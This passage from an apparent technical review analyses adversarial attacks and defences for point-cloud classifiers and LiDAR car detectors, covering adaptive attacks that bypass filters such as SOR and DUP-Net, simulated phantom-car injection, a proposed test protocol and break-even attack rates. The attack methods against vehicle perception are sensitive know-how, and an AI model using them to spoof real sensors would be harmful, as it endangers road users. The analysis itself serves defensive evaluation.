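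If only one defence in a comparison has no adjustable setting, the others can be tuned to match its clean loss, as Zhang and colleagues did when they compared two rivals with PointCert. If two defences have no such setting, they can be clearly ranked only when one is at least as good as the other on both clean loss and accuracy under attack. On PointNet, hybrid training has a lower clean loss than adversarial training and is more accurate against clusters, so it is the better choice against that attack. Against single points, adversarial training is 0.8 percentage points more accurate but loses 0.7 percentage points more on clean clouds, so the table doesn't show which is better.

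Any defence that modifies the input can be made weaker by applying it to a random subset of inputs. IF-Defense loses 2.8 points of clean accuracy on PointNet, so applying it to half of all clouds would lose 1.4 points. Accuracy against single added points would then be about 42%, halfway between 0.0% without the defence and 84.2% with it. SOR reaches 80.9% at a similar clean loss. IF-Defense can achieve at least 42% at that loss, and adjusting a setting inside a method would usually do better than applying it at random. APC, for example, could move each point only part of the way along its correction, though Jung and colleagues did not try this.

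### Tuning on the test set

Choosing settings on the test set favours the defence with the most settings to try. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error of 0.5 percentage points. The best of the 20 will look about 0.9 points better than it is. In practice the bias is smaller, because every setting is tested on the same objects and the errors are therefore correlated. It could still determine many of the close rankings in this field.

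The comparison also depends on which defences are tuned. *PWAVEP* compares its method with a simple low-pass filter whose cutoff the team found by a search, but it describes no such search for SOR. This may partly explain the low-pass filter's lead over SOR.

When defences are compared, the attacks used for tuning should differ from those in the final test, or the result will overstate how well a defence handles unfamiliar attacks. For example, the wavelet method in *PWAVEP* uses features from one layer inside the classifier, and the best layer varied with the attack and the data. The paper recommends finding that layer with a brief test on a small validation set, which is sound advice for a user who knows what attack to expect.

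### Matches that do not carry over

Defences matched for clean loss on one network can differ on another, as happens with SRS and SOR on PointNet and DGCNN. The match can also fail on another dataset or on sparser clouds, where SOR's clean loss rises sharply. A study that covers three networks and two datasets therefore needs six matches, and may need six different settings for the same filter.

Most studies instead keep the settings that Zhou and colleagues chose in 2018. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) still drops 500 points in SRS, and *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) runs SOR with k = 2 and α = 1.1. Both papers present attacks, so a poorly tuned filter makes their results look stronger. An attack that succeeds against SOR at α = 1.1 might fail at a lower α that reduces clean accuracy only slightly more.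 Calling an attack "undefendable" would require testing the filters over their whole range of settings.

### Equal averages, unequal harm

Two defences with the same clean loss can misclassify different kinds of object. According to Huang and colleagues, ModelNet40 has about 900 chairs but less than a tenth as many bowls. Misclassifying 20 more chairs adds the same overall clean loss as misclassifying 20 more bowls, but it affects about 2% of the chairs, compared with more than 22% of the bowls.

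Classes with similar shapes are also at risk. Huang and colleagues name night stands and dressers, desks and tables, and vases and flower pots. A defence that smooths away small details could make these pairs harder to tell apart without affecting the classification of airplanes and guitars.

Matching defences on mean class accuracy gives rare classes more weight, but large losses in a few classes can still be averaged out. A second limit, on the loss in any group of classes that the application depends on, offers better protection. For example, the limits could be 1 point overall and 5 points in any such group.

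### Matching in recent work

Neither of the two broad comparisons of defences from 2026 compares them at equal clean loss. Jung and colleagues run each defence at a single setting, but they list all the clean accuracies, so a reader can look for defences that happen to match. *PWAVEP* shows a clean loss of about 1 percentage point for its own method but gives no clean-loss figure for the defences it is compared with.

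Against added points on DGCNN, the wavelet method leads risk-optimised removal by 3 percentage points, but this lead is hard to interpret because the two methods' clean losses could easily differ by more than that, in either direction.

Two papers are too few to show how common it is to match defences on clean loss, and other work from 2025 and 2026 may do so. But they show that a study can still compare many defences without matching, five years after *PointGuard*. Matching would add little work for a filter like SOR. Trying ten settings on 1,000 clean validation clouds takes 10,000 classifications, about as many as four runs through the ModelNet40 test set.

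## Testing against attackers who know more or less than assumed

A comparison at equal clean loss is only as reliable as the attack used to measure protection. Most studies create attacked clouds by fooling the undefended classifier, then pass the finished clouds through each defence. Zhou and colleagues call this the "vanilla attack scenario", in which the attacker does not know that a filter exists. This is convenient because one set of attacked clouds can test every defence, but the attack is not adapted to any of them.

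A defence has a big advantage when the attacker doesn't know about it, because the attacker then has no reason to push the input further than just past the decision boundary, where many kinds of disturbance can undo the attack. Most of the reported gains for filters and repairs come from tests against such attackers, so they may not hold against one who plans for the defence. Certified defences such as PointCert are an exception, because their guarantees cover every attack up to a stated size.

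### Attacks that take the filter into account

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, tested two leading defences of the time, DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++, against attackers who knew how the defences worked. They ran the same kind of targeted attack on DUP-Net with three levels of attacker knowledge. The table gives PointNet's percentage accuracy on ModelNet40.

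| What the attack took into account | No defence | Upsampler only | Full DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.0 | 23.9 | 84.5 |
| Classifier and upsampler | 2.3 | 0.0 | 74.7 |
| Classifier, upsampler and SOR | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Each attack reduced accuracy to zero on exactly the system it was designed against. The original DUP-Net paper also reports 84.5%, and the 0.0% comes from the same defence with the same SOR settings. Full knowledge required a larger change, with total displacement rising from 0.77 to 1.62, or about 0.05 per point if spread evenly over the cloud. Sun and colleagues still found the attacked clouds almost indistinguishable from the originals by eye.

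Another attack, which does as much damage as it can within a fixed limit, needed much smaller shifts. It reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% while moving each coordinate by at most 0.01. The paper calls this attack adaptive in one place and naive in another. It probably took the defence into account, because Jung and colleagues measured 84.5% accuracy for DUP-Net under an attack of the same type that ignored the defence.

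GvG-PointNet++ checks for tampering inside the network. It predicts the object's centre from each local group of points and ignores groups whose prediction is too far off. The original tests attacked only the classification. When Sun and colleagues attacked the centre predictions instead, accuracy fell from 5.4% to 0.0% with shifts of up to 0.05, but only from 30.6% to 17.9% with shifts of up to 0.01. The 100% attack success rate in their abstract holds for DUP-Net, but for GvG-PointNet++ it holds only at the larger shift limits.

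### Why a missing gradient gives no lasting protection

Zhou and colleagues expected SOR to be hard to bypass because it is not differentiable. Many attacks follow the classifier's gradient, but SOR either keeps or removes each point. Shifting a point slightly usually doesn't change that decision, and at the threshold the decision flips suddenly, so SOR has no useful gradient to follow.

An attacker doesn't need a gradient through statistical outlier removal (SOR). SOR doesn't change the coordinates of the points it keeps, so the gradient of the rest of the system is still a good guide for moving those points. More generally, an attacker can replace a step that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or use no gradients and learn from the system's outputs over repeated queries.

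Researchers call this weakness gradient obfuscation. The defence makes it harder for an attacker to find adversarial clouds using gradients, but the clouds still exist. Many image defences had already failed for this reason, so Sun and colleagues suspected that point-cloud defences had the same weakness.

### How later defences responded

Sun and colleagues recommended adversarial training, which doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker, but its results were modest. An adversarially trained PointNet scored 80.5% on clean clouds and 16.1% under a 200-step attack with shifts of up to 0.05. Max pooling was part of the problem because it sends the training signal for each channel to a single point. Replacing it with a learned pooling step that first sorts each channel's values raised the scores to 82.7% and 33.6%. With more training effort and no random rotation of the objects, accuracy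 under attack reached 47.0%.

Some later papers on repair included their own tests of adaptive attacks. For the diffusion method PointDP, Sun and colleagues approximated the gradient through the repair and attacked six classifiers in two sets of tests. Accuracy was 70.7% to 79.2% under their strongest attack, compared with 86.8% to 88.2% on clean clouds. PointDP did much better than DUP-Net, but they admit that it still relies on gradient obfuscation, so a better approximation of the gradient could lower these figures.

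*Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) presents a defence that keeps retraining the classifier on repaired clouds while the classifier is in use. In its adaptive tests, the attacker sees the classifier's outputs after the repair. The paper also tests attacks made without access to the network, to check that the defence doesn't succeed merely because the classifier keeps changing.

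### Attacks built to survive filtering

Two attack papers from 2025 directly measure how much of an attack survives a filter. *RDPA*, by Shi, Chen and colleagues, shifts 36 of a cloud's 1,024 points. It trains a network to produce the shifts and penalises isolated points in much the same way as SOR identifies them, so the attack is partly adaptive. MAT-Adv, from *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, is not designed around the filters. It describes the object as a set of spheres that fit inside it, alters the spheres, and replaces every point in the cloud with one sampled from their surfaces, keeping the number of points the same.

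The table gives the untargeted attack success rate (ASR) on PointNet in per cent. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the earlier attacks MAE and Al-Adv change about 40 points.

| Attack | Data | No defence | SRS | SOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ModelNet40 | 89.4 | 17.6 | 13.8 |
| Al-Adv | ModelNet40 | 92.4 | 50.3 | 16.7 |
| RDPA | ModelNet40 | 93.5 | 89.6 | 81.4 |
| RDPA | ScanObjectNN | 95.2 | 90.8 | 85.4 |
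| MAT-Adv | ShapeNet Part | 100.0 | 90.4 | 71.6 |
| MAT-Adv | ModelNet10 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 76.2 |

Without the penalty on isolated points, RDPA's success rate against SOR fell from 81.4% to 57.4%, while its success rate without a defence rose slightly, to 95.4%. Planning for SOR therefore makes the attack only slightly less successful when there is no defence. It also makes the change more visible, since the largest displacement was nearly five times that of MAE.

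MAT-Adv also had considerable success against repairs, fooling PointNet on ShapeNet Part in 63.7% of cases with DUP-Net and 42.0% with IF-Defense. But these tests allowed shifts of up to 0.45 along each axis. If the clouds had the usual scale, that is nine times 0.05, the shift at which people can only just recognise an object. The paper also tests a limit of 0.18, but only without defences. For all six attacks, its ShapeNet results for PointConv under filters and repairs are identical to those for DGCNN. This is apparently a copying error, so the PointConv results should not count as separate evidence.

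*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* reports an attack that survives defences even better. Its ASR on PointNet was 94.2% without a defence, 90.4% with SRS and 93.1% with SOR. The attack doesn't use the classifier's gradients, but it steers each cloud towards an object of another class. Some of the resulting clouds may really look like that class, in which case no filter could restore the original label.

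None of these attacks adds points. The diffusion paper's loss compares each point of the new cloud with one point of the original, which requires both clouds to have the same number of points, although the abstract uses the term "adversarial points". *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) also only moves existing points. There is much less evidence on injected points that can survive a filter. The closest result is from Zhou and colleagues, who used added points to attack their PointNet with built-in random dropping directly and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

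The principle should carry over, because an attacker can choose positions that SOR will keep, such as tight groups near the surface. The size of the effect may differ, because an attacker who can only add points leaves the whole real surface in place for a repair to use, while one who shifts points can distort that surface.

### Attacks crafted on another network

An attacker may also know less than the tests assume and have access only to a substitute network. Zhou and colleagues used PointNet to craft adversarial point clouds, then tested them on two other networks. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

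| Attack on PointNet | DGCNN | DGCNN with DUP-Net | PointNet++ | PointNet++ with DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted points | 91.2 | 40.7 | 89.5 | 84.3 |
| Added points, Hausdorff | 51.4 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 48.3 |
| Added points, Chamfer | 50.8 | 26.7 | 51.0 | 48.5 |
| 200 points deleted | 67.9 | 26.7 | 75.6 | 67.3 |

DUP-Net lowered accuracy in every case. The shifted points had hardly affected DGCNN, so the defence caused nearly all of the 50-percentage-point drop. DUP-Net also cuts DGCNN's accuracy on clean clouds to about 54%, which is a simpler explanation than the one Zhou and colleagues gave, that the two networks differ in structure.

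Attacks that added points transferred between networks much better than attacks that shifted them, so here DUP-Net had damage to repair. It still failed on PointNet++, where it lowers accuracy on clean inputs by only about one percentage point. An injection attack crafted on a network other than its target can therefore be harmful, and DUP-Net does not repair the damage.

SRS can do similar damage. RDPA clouds crafted on PointNet fooled DGCNN in 15.6% of cases without a defence, 54.9% with SRS and 12.2% with SOR. Al-Adv's success rate rose from 1.3% without a defence to 28.8% with SRS. Most of these errors probably come from SRS alone, because Al-Adv had almost no effect on DGCNN without a defence, although Shi and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits the gaps SRS leaves. A test of SRS on clean clouds would have shown how many errors it causes by itself.

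Defences sometimes help against adversarial clouds transferred from another network. MAT-Adv clouds crafted on PointNet fooled an undefended DGCNN in 48.0% of cases. The rate fell to 30.9% with DUP-Net, 26.2% with SRS, 17.1% with SOR and 10.6% with IF-Defense. These tests used ShapeNet Part, whose 16 categories are so easy to tell apart that undefended networks score about 99% on clean clouds. A defence probably causes fewer errors of its own on this dataset, and the attack caused many errors that a defence could correct.

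### A test protocol

The following steps would reveal most of the problems above.

1. State what the attacker knows. The term "white-box" is not enough. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), a study of image defences, a white-box attacker knows everything about both the classifier and the defence, whereas most point-cloud papers apply the term to an attacker who knows only the classifier. *PurSAMERE* (2026), another paper on image defences, sets a good example. It separates an attack with partial knowledge from one in which the attacker has the whole defence, including the seed of its random number generator.

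2. Attack the whole pipeline, from the incoming cloud to the final label. Because the approximate gradients may be poor, also run an attack that uses only queries. If that attack does better, the defence is probably hiding its gradients. Clouds crafted on other networks belong in the test too, alongside clean clouds, so that damage by the defence doesn't pass for success by the attacker.

3. Average over the defence's randomness. A random defence gives a slightly different gradient on each run, so a fair attack averages over many runs, and the reported accuracy should be an average as well. It also matters how often an attacker can try. If SRS classifies an attacked cloud correctly 90% of the time and each run is independent, ten submissions produce at least one error with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

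4. Vary the number of points that the attacker can add or change. The worst case need not be the largest number. RDPA's ASR rose up to 36 points, then fell, and recovered slightly only beyond 128.

5. Check that stronger attacks do more harm. Accuracy should keep falling as the attacker gets more steps or a larger limit, and without any limit it should approach zero. If it levels off early, the attack has probably got stuck. When the original type of attack on GvG-PointNet++ got four times as much total displacement, accuracy fell only from 25.2% to 15.4%. An informed attack with the larger allowance reduced it to 2.1%.

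### Two recent defences under the protocol

The table applies these steps to two defences from 2026, the learned repair APC of Jung and colleagues and the wavelet method in *PWAVEP*.

| Step | APC | Wavelet method |
|---|---|---|
| State the attacker's knowledge | Partly: "white-box", applied to the classifier | Partly: full access to the classifier and data, no mention of the defence |
| Attack the whole pipeline | Not reported | Not reported |
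| Average over randomness | No repeated runs reported, but little need, as the repair has no random step | Yes, averages of five runs |
| Vary the number of points | Not reported | Not reported; one test with added points |
| Check that stronger attacks do more harm | Not reported | Not reported |

Both papers describe their setting as the hardest for a defender, but neither reports a test against an attacker who knows the defence. The PointDP paper had already reported such tests in 2022, including some that averaged over the defence's randomness and some that didn't use gradients.

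Jung and colleagues use 11 different attacks on ModelNet40, but a wide range of attacks does not make up for weak ones. Their fixed-limit attack left even an undefended PointNet++ with 48.2% accuracy. An adversarially trained PointNet scored 85.8% under it, almost the same as its 85.9% on clean clouds. The 200-step attack of 2020 left a similarly trained network with 16.1%. Their training was not identical, but such a large gap suggests that the newer attack was weak or aimed at the original network.

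The wavelet method ranks points by their effect on the classifier, and a small shift can change the ranking abruptly. Gradients through the whole pipeline may therefore be unreliable, so query-based attacks would be a useful check. The method deletes or directly smooths only a tenth of the points, so an informed attacker could concentrate on a change that survives in the rest.

The test would be easier to run on APC because its code is public and, apart from SOR, its pipeline consists of networks that an attacker can differentiate directly. DUP-Net also places SOR and a differentiable network in front of the classifier, and its accuracy fell from 84.5% to zero once the attack included both. APC was trained on attacked clouds and might be more robust, but its average accuracy of 84.7% on PointNet comes entirely from attacks that did not take APC into account.

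## Judging deployment value from benchmark results

A benchmark tests many attacks and systems under the same conditions. The more realistic those conditions are, the more useful the results are for deciding whether to deploy a defence. That decision also requires estimates of how often attacks will happen and how much harm an error would do, which no benchmark can provide.

### The first broad benchmark for single objects

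In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered white-box attacks unrealistic because a real attacker rarely has the victim's network. They crafted every attacked cloud on one PointNet and tested it on eight other networks, including a second PointNet with different training settings. The attacker also knew nothing about the defence. Of the 11 untargeted attacks on ModelNet40, one added 100 single points, one deleted 200 points and nine shifted points by up to 0.16 along each axis. They left out attacks that add clusters of points because people would notice the clusters.

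Their best defence combined SOR with the surface reconstruction from IF-Defense and a new step called hybrid training. For this step, they split the training objects of each class into equal parts and attacked each part differently, by adding 200 points, deleting 300 or shifting points by up to 0.20. They then added the attacked clouds to the training data. Hybrid training with SOR did almost as well as all three steps together, while SOR with reconstruction did clearly worse, so most of the gain came from hybrid training.

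The combination averaged 83.45% accuracy, compared with 67.06% for undefended networks. Ji and colleagues describe the first figure as accuracy against attacks, but both averages match their table only if clean accuracy is included. On attacked clouds alone, the combination averages 83.1% and undefended networks 65.1%.

The next table compares these published averages with accuracy against added points alone, averaged over the eight networks. All figures are in per cent.

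| Defence | Published average | Added points only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.06 | 79.9 |
| SOR | 75.19 | 88.3 |
| IF-Defense | 78.40 | 86.9 |
| Hybrid training | 79.35 | 86.4 |
| Combination | 83.45 | 87.4 |

SOR alone did best against added points. The combination did best overall because it did better against other attacks. Under a shifting attack, for example, DGCNN scored 18.0% with SOR and 72.9% with the combination. A user worried only about injected points would have little reason to retrain a network.

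The average for hybrid training is doubtful because, on four of the eight networks, hybrid training's accuracies under two of the attacks match those of IF-Defense to the second decimal. Eight exact matches are very unlikely by chance, so they probably come from a copying error.

The attacks were also weak. An undefended PointNet correctly classified 71.8% of the clouds with added points, but scored 0.0% in the white-box tests by Jung and colleagues. Ji and colleagues conclude that most earlier attacks may not work in practice. That may be too optimistic, because they assume that attackers know the victim's architecture and can train a copy of it, yet in the main results the attacker used the right architecture for only one of the eight networks.

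When attacks are this weak, a defence can easily reduce accuracy more than the attack does. SOR lowered DGCNN's accuracy under point deletion from 73.1% to 66.9%. Ji and colleagues noticed several such cases and also attribute them to attacks that transfer poorly, combined with filters that alter the shape.

Three years later, hybrid training with a different mix of attacks served as a baseline for APC. It averaged 80.1% on PointNet against white-box attacks, compared with 84.7% for APC.

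### Phantom cars in traffic

Results for single objects don't show how often a detector will report a car that isn't there. *ATLAS*, from June 2026, measures this for nine detectors on 195 Waymo driving sequences. It takes the LiDAR returns of real vehicles and replays them as phantom cars in other scenes, 15 to 20 metres ahead of the vehicle and up to 3 metres to either side. Ray casting removes the real points that the phantom would hide and the phantom points that real objects would hide.

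Each phantom has 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points. It either stays at a constant distance from the moving vehicle, as if the attacker were driving alongside, or stays at a fixed position in the world, like a parked car. It lasts for 32 scans, or about three seconds, and is followed by 32 clean scans.

The injection attack succeeds if any reported box overlaps the phantom's box by at least 0.7, measured as the volume the boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. The deletion attack removes 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a real vehicle. It succeeds if no reported box overlaps that vehicle's box by at least 0.7. To imitate real equipment, the simulated laser sometimes fails to fire, depending on the distance.

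The table shows the ASR for the largest phantoms at a fixed position and for deletion in a 60-degree sector. The mAP figures are for clean scans and for scans with those phantoms.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean mAP | mAP with phantoms | Injection ASR | Deletion ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
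| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

MSF-8f detected the phantom in more than half of the attacked scans, yet its mAP fell by only 0.3 points. The Waymo data has about 12 million boxes in some 230,000 scans, or roughly 50 real objects per scan. The benchmark puts a phantom in just under half of the scans, so MSF-8f produces about one extra false box in every four scans. These boxes hardly affect an average over all real objects, and they lower precision for only one of the three classes, but a single one can make a vehicle brake.

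A stricter confidence threshold would not solve the problem. For most detectors and settings, at least 20% of the reported phantoms had a confidence above 0.7. A threshold high enough to reject them would also reject many real objects.

Adding points helped the attacker mainly up to about 500. In the fixed-position version, phantoms of the three sizes fooled MSF-8f in 23%, 49% and 54% of cases. The PLA-LiDAR attack had already reached 4,200 points in 2023, so the number of points no longer limits this kind of attack on sensors that are easy to spoof.

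LoGoNet also uses camera images, which showed no phantom, but it did slightly worse than CenterPoint. It uses the images to enrich the LiDAR data but doesn't check whether the two sensors agree, so adding a camera doesn't by itself protect a vehicle.

*ATLAS* doesn't test any earlier filter or scene check, such as SOR, CARLO or ADoPT. It therefore measures how much protection these detectors need, but not how much an existing defence would provide. Its attacks are also simulated, and it leaves tests with real spoofing equipment to later work.

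### Are better detectors easier to fool?

Detectors with higher clean mAP tend to resist deletion better but report more phantom objects. There are exceptions, such as DSVT, which has a much higher clean mAP than CenterPoint-4f but a lower injection ASR.

The results separate more clearly by the number of scans a detector uses. Detectors that use one scan have an injection ASR of 0.32 to 0.37, while those that use several range from 0.45 to 0.54. CenterPoint-4f has the same basic design as CenterPoint but combines four scans, which raised the ASR from 0.32 to 0.45. This makes sense for a phantom that stays in one place, because its points accumulate across scans like those of a parked car.

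These detectors don't discount a car because it is missing from older scans. In one deletion test with CenterPoint-4f, the attack success rate rose to about 0.47 when only the newest scan was attacked, and to about 0.9 when all four were. It fell to about 0.15 once the newest scan was clean again, although the other three were still attacked. The detectors seem to rely mainly on the newest scan and use the others for refinement.

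Part of the trend may come from how the benchmark counts success. A detector that draws accurate boxes reaches the required overlap of 0.7 more often, both for phantoms and for real cars. This raises its injection ASR, lowers its deletion ASR and improves its clean mAP. A less accurate detector might report the same phantom with an overlap of 0.6, which would count as a failed attack even though the vehicle would still brake. Results at a lower overlap threshold would show how much of the trend remains.

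*ATLAS* suggests that the cause is instead a common training method that pastes extra objects into scans. According to *Real3D-Aug* (2022), the method first appeared with the detector SECOND. It copies the points of labelled objects from other scans and inserts them unchanged, discarding only objects that collide with something. It doesn't remove the points that a new object should hide, so a training scan can contain a car with visible road behind it, where a real car would cast a shadow. *ATLAS* argues that a detector trained this way learns to accept inserted objects, and that detectors accept them more readily the better they learn the training data.

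The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Real-Aug* (2023) replaced ordinary pasting with a method that puts objects in realistic places with realistic headings, and the detector then produced fewer false boxes in the paper's example scenes. Nobody had attacked those scenes, so they don't show whether realistic pasting protects against phantoms. It might even make things worse, because the phantoms in the benchmark are recordings of real cars that hide the points behind them, so they resemble realistically pasted cars more closely than crudely pasted ones.

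A simpler explanation is that a detector good at recognising real cars will also recognise recordings of them. To separate the two explanations, one could train the same detector with and without pasting and compare injection ASRs, but *ATLAS* reports no such experiment.

### A memory module as a remedy

*ATLAS* tested one remedy, adding a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) to PHiM. LOT predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied, compares the prediction with the incoming points, and removes voxels it classifies as unreliable before detection. PHiM processes a scan sector by sector, so LOT can use earlier sectors of the same scan as memory.

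PHiM was trained on a twentieth of the Waymo data, and the attacks were run on a fifth of the benchmark. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, with and without LOT.

| Attack | PHiM | PHiM with LOT |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom moving with the vehicle, 100–200 points | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| Phantom moving with the vehicle, 300–500 points | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Phantom moving with the vehicle, 500–1,000 points | 28.2 | 27.5 |
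| Phantom at a fixed position, 100–200 points | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Phantom at a fixed position, 300–500 points | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| Phantom at a fixed position, 500–1,000 points | 31.7 | 32.3 |
| Deletion, 10 degrees | 95.0 | 93.0 |
| Deletion, 60 degrees | 86.8 | 82.3 |

LOT reduced the attack success rate for all six sector widths in the deletion tests, by between 0.03 and 4.6 percentage points, but raised it in five of the six injection settings, by up to 5.7 points. On clean scans, it increased mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, so a developer who looked only at mAP would have adopted it.

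*ATLAS* takes the injection results as support for its theory about pasted objects. Of the two causes it considers, training is the likelier, because the memory covers only one scan and errors could not have built up from scan to scan. But LOT's own training could also explain the results, because LOT learned what counts as occupied from the boxes that annotators drew around real objects. A phantom made of real car returns fits that description well, so LOT could accept it whether or not PHiM had trained on pasted objects.

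### When mAP does fall

Injected points can also lower mAP sharply if they affect many real objects at once. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on nuScenes and Waymo. PointPillars and PillarNeSt divide the scene into vertical columns called pillars, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use voxels. In the white-box attacks, the attacker adds, shifts or deletes points to reduce the detector's confidence in real objects.

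The table shows the share of average precision that each detector lost on nuScenes, in per cent. "Vulnerable users" combines pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| Detector | Cars, added points | Cars, shifted points | Vulnerable users, added points | Vulnerable users, shifted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 85.4 | 10.0 | 36.5 | 23.9 |
| PillarNeSt | 32.2 | 20.2 | 54.8 | 38.9 |
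| CenterPoint | 3.9 | 65.5 | 21.9 | 85.8 |
| FocalFormer3D | 7.8 | 38.9 | 31.8 | 81.5 |

Added points damaged the pillar-based detectors most, and shifted points damaged the voxel-based ones most. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that pillars blur small shifts but mix added points with real ones. Choosing CenterPoint to protect cars against injected points would therefore expose the vehicle to shifting attacks. Even with CenterPoint, added points reduced precision for vulnerable road users by more than a fifth.

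Like *ATLAS*, the study argues that mAP is not enough to judge robustness. Under some attacks, the detector still found an object but turned its box in the wrong direction, which could mislead the software that predicts where a car will go. Shifting points also worked about as well within 20 metres as further away, although nearby objects have more points.

The two studies define attack success rate (ASR) differently. Chandorkar and colleagues exclude objects that the detector already missed on clean scans, and they count an attack as successful if the label is wrong or the confidence falls below 0.15. Their rates therefore cannot be compared with the other study's rates for phantom cars.

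They also conclude that detectors resist black-box attacks well, because LiDAttack never lowered average precision by more than about 2.6%. One weak result with one attack is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. LiDAttack did far better against PointPillars in its inventors' own tests, and the phantom cars in *ATLAS* work without any access to the detector.

### When a defence raises overall accuracy

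Most studies report accuracy when nobody attacks and when every input is attacked, but a deployed system will meet a mixture. If a share ρ of inputs is attacked, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, calculate overall accuracy as

(1 − ρ) · clean accuracy + ρ · adversarial accuracy

Let L be a defence's clean loss and G its gain in adversarial accuracy, both in percentage points. The defence loses (1 − ρ) · L on clean inputs and gains ρ · G on attacked ones. It therefore raises overall accuracy if

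ρ > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the break-even share. Jung and colleagues do not report break-even shares, but the accuracies they report are enough to calculate them. The results below are for attacks with single added points.

| Defence and network | Data | L | G | Break-even share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC, PointNet | ModelNet40 | 1.0 | 86.4 | 1.1% |
| SOR, PointNet | ModelNet40 | 1.3 | 80.9 | 1.6% |
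| SOR, DGCNN | ModelNet40 | 2.6 | 80.5 | 3.1% |
| SRS, DGCNN | ModelNet40 | 10.8 | 74.2 | 13% |
| SOR, PointNet++ | ModelNet40 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 22% |
| DUP-Net, DGCNN | ModelNet40 | 35.9 | 45.6 | 44% |
| IF-Defense, PointNet | ScanObjectNN | 37.1 | 43.9 | 46% |

If 20 of 1,000 clouds are attacked, an undefended PointNet classifies about 858 correctly, and SOR raises this to 862. If only 10 are attacked, the undefended network classifies 867 correctly, and SOR lowers this to 862. On scans, IF-Defense improves overall accuracy only if nearly half of all inputs are attacked, which seems unlikely outside a laboratory.

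A high break-even share does not necessarily mean that a filter is bad. On PointNet++, SOR lowers clean accuracy by only one percentage point, but the network resists single added points so well that the filter can add little. Added clusters do fool the network, and against them SOR's break-even share is 1.4%.

The break-even share of attacked inputs also depends on what the attacker knows. In these tests, the attacker had full access to the classifier but ignored the defence, which makes the defence's gain look large. In the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, where attacks are generated on another network, the break-even share for SOR rises to 4.6% on PointNet and 16% on DGCNN. An attacker who plans for the defence can eliminate the gain. One such attack cut DUP-Net's accuracy to zero, so no share of attacked inputs would have made DUP-Net worthwhile against it.

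According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), measured adversarial accuracy for image classifiers is also usually only an upper limit, so the true trade-off is uncertain. For the same reason, the break-even shares in the table are probably too low for a defender who expects informed attackers.

Clean loss is also uncertain. If SOR makes 60 right answers wrong and 28 wrong answers right, as in the earlier example, its clean loss has a 95% margin of about ±0.7 percentage points. The break-even share on PointNet could then be from about 0.7% to 2.5%.

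Samsinger and colleagues used published results for an adversarially trained image classifier and found that the defence was worth using only when more than about 17% of inputs were attacked. They also treat that share as the attacker's choice. An attacker who has to pay for each attempt may give up once a defence makes success unlikely, so the defence's measured gain can leave out the attacks it deterred.

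### Weighing errors by harm

The rule so far treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on an attacked input does w times as much harm on average as an error on a clean one, the condition becomes

ρ > L / (L + w · G)

With w = 100, the break-even share for SOR on PointNet falls from 1.6% to 0.016%, or about one input in 6,200. It falls to 0.15% for SRS on DGCNN and to 0.84% for IF-Defense on scanned objects.

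Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, also give the two kinds of error separate costs, which they note can differ by orders of magnitude. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster will have moved the money out of reach. They still advise most companies against robust models, because attacks are rare and other safeguards are often cheaper.

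*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm.

The value of a defence against rare attacks with serious consequences is harder to judge, because it depends on the attack rate and w, and neither is well known. If one input in a million is attacked, SOR on PointNet reduces total harm only if w exceeds about 16,000. The threshold is about 146,000 for SRS on DGCNN and about 845,000 for IF-Defense on scans.

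Such large values can be reasonable, because most ordinary errors happen where they hardly matter, such as a misread object far from the road, while an attacker can choose the worst moment. But some ordinary errors are as serious as any attack. If a filter removes the few points on a distant pedestrian, the resulting harm counts among the clean errors. Averaging over all clean errors would hide that harm, so it is better to estimate harm separately for the errors that a defence adds.

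For driving, the share of attacked scans is also a poor unit. A vehicle receives ten scans a second, and one attack may last for dozens of them. It makes more sense to count dangerous events over many hours of driving. The following figures are invented:

- A fleet drives a million hours and meets one phantom attack per 10,000 hours, or 100 attacks.
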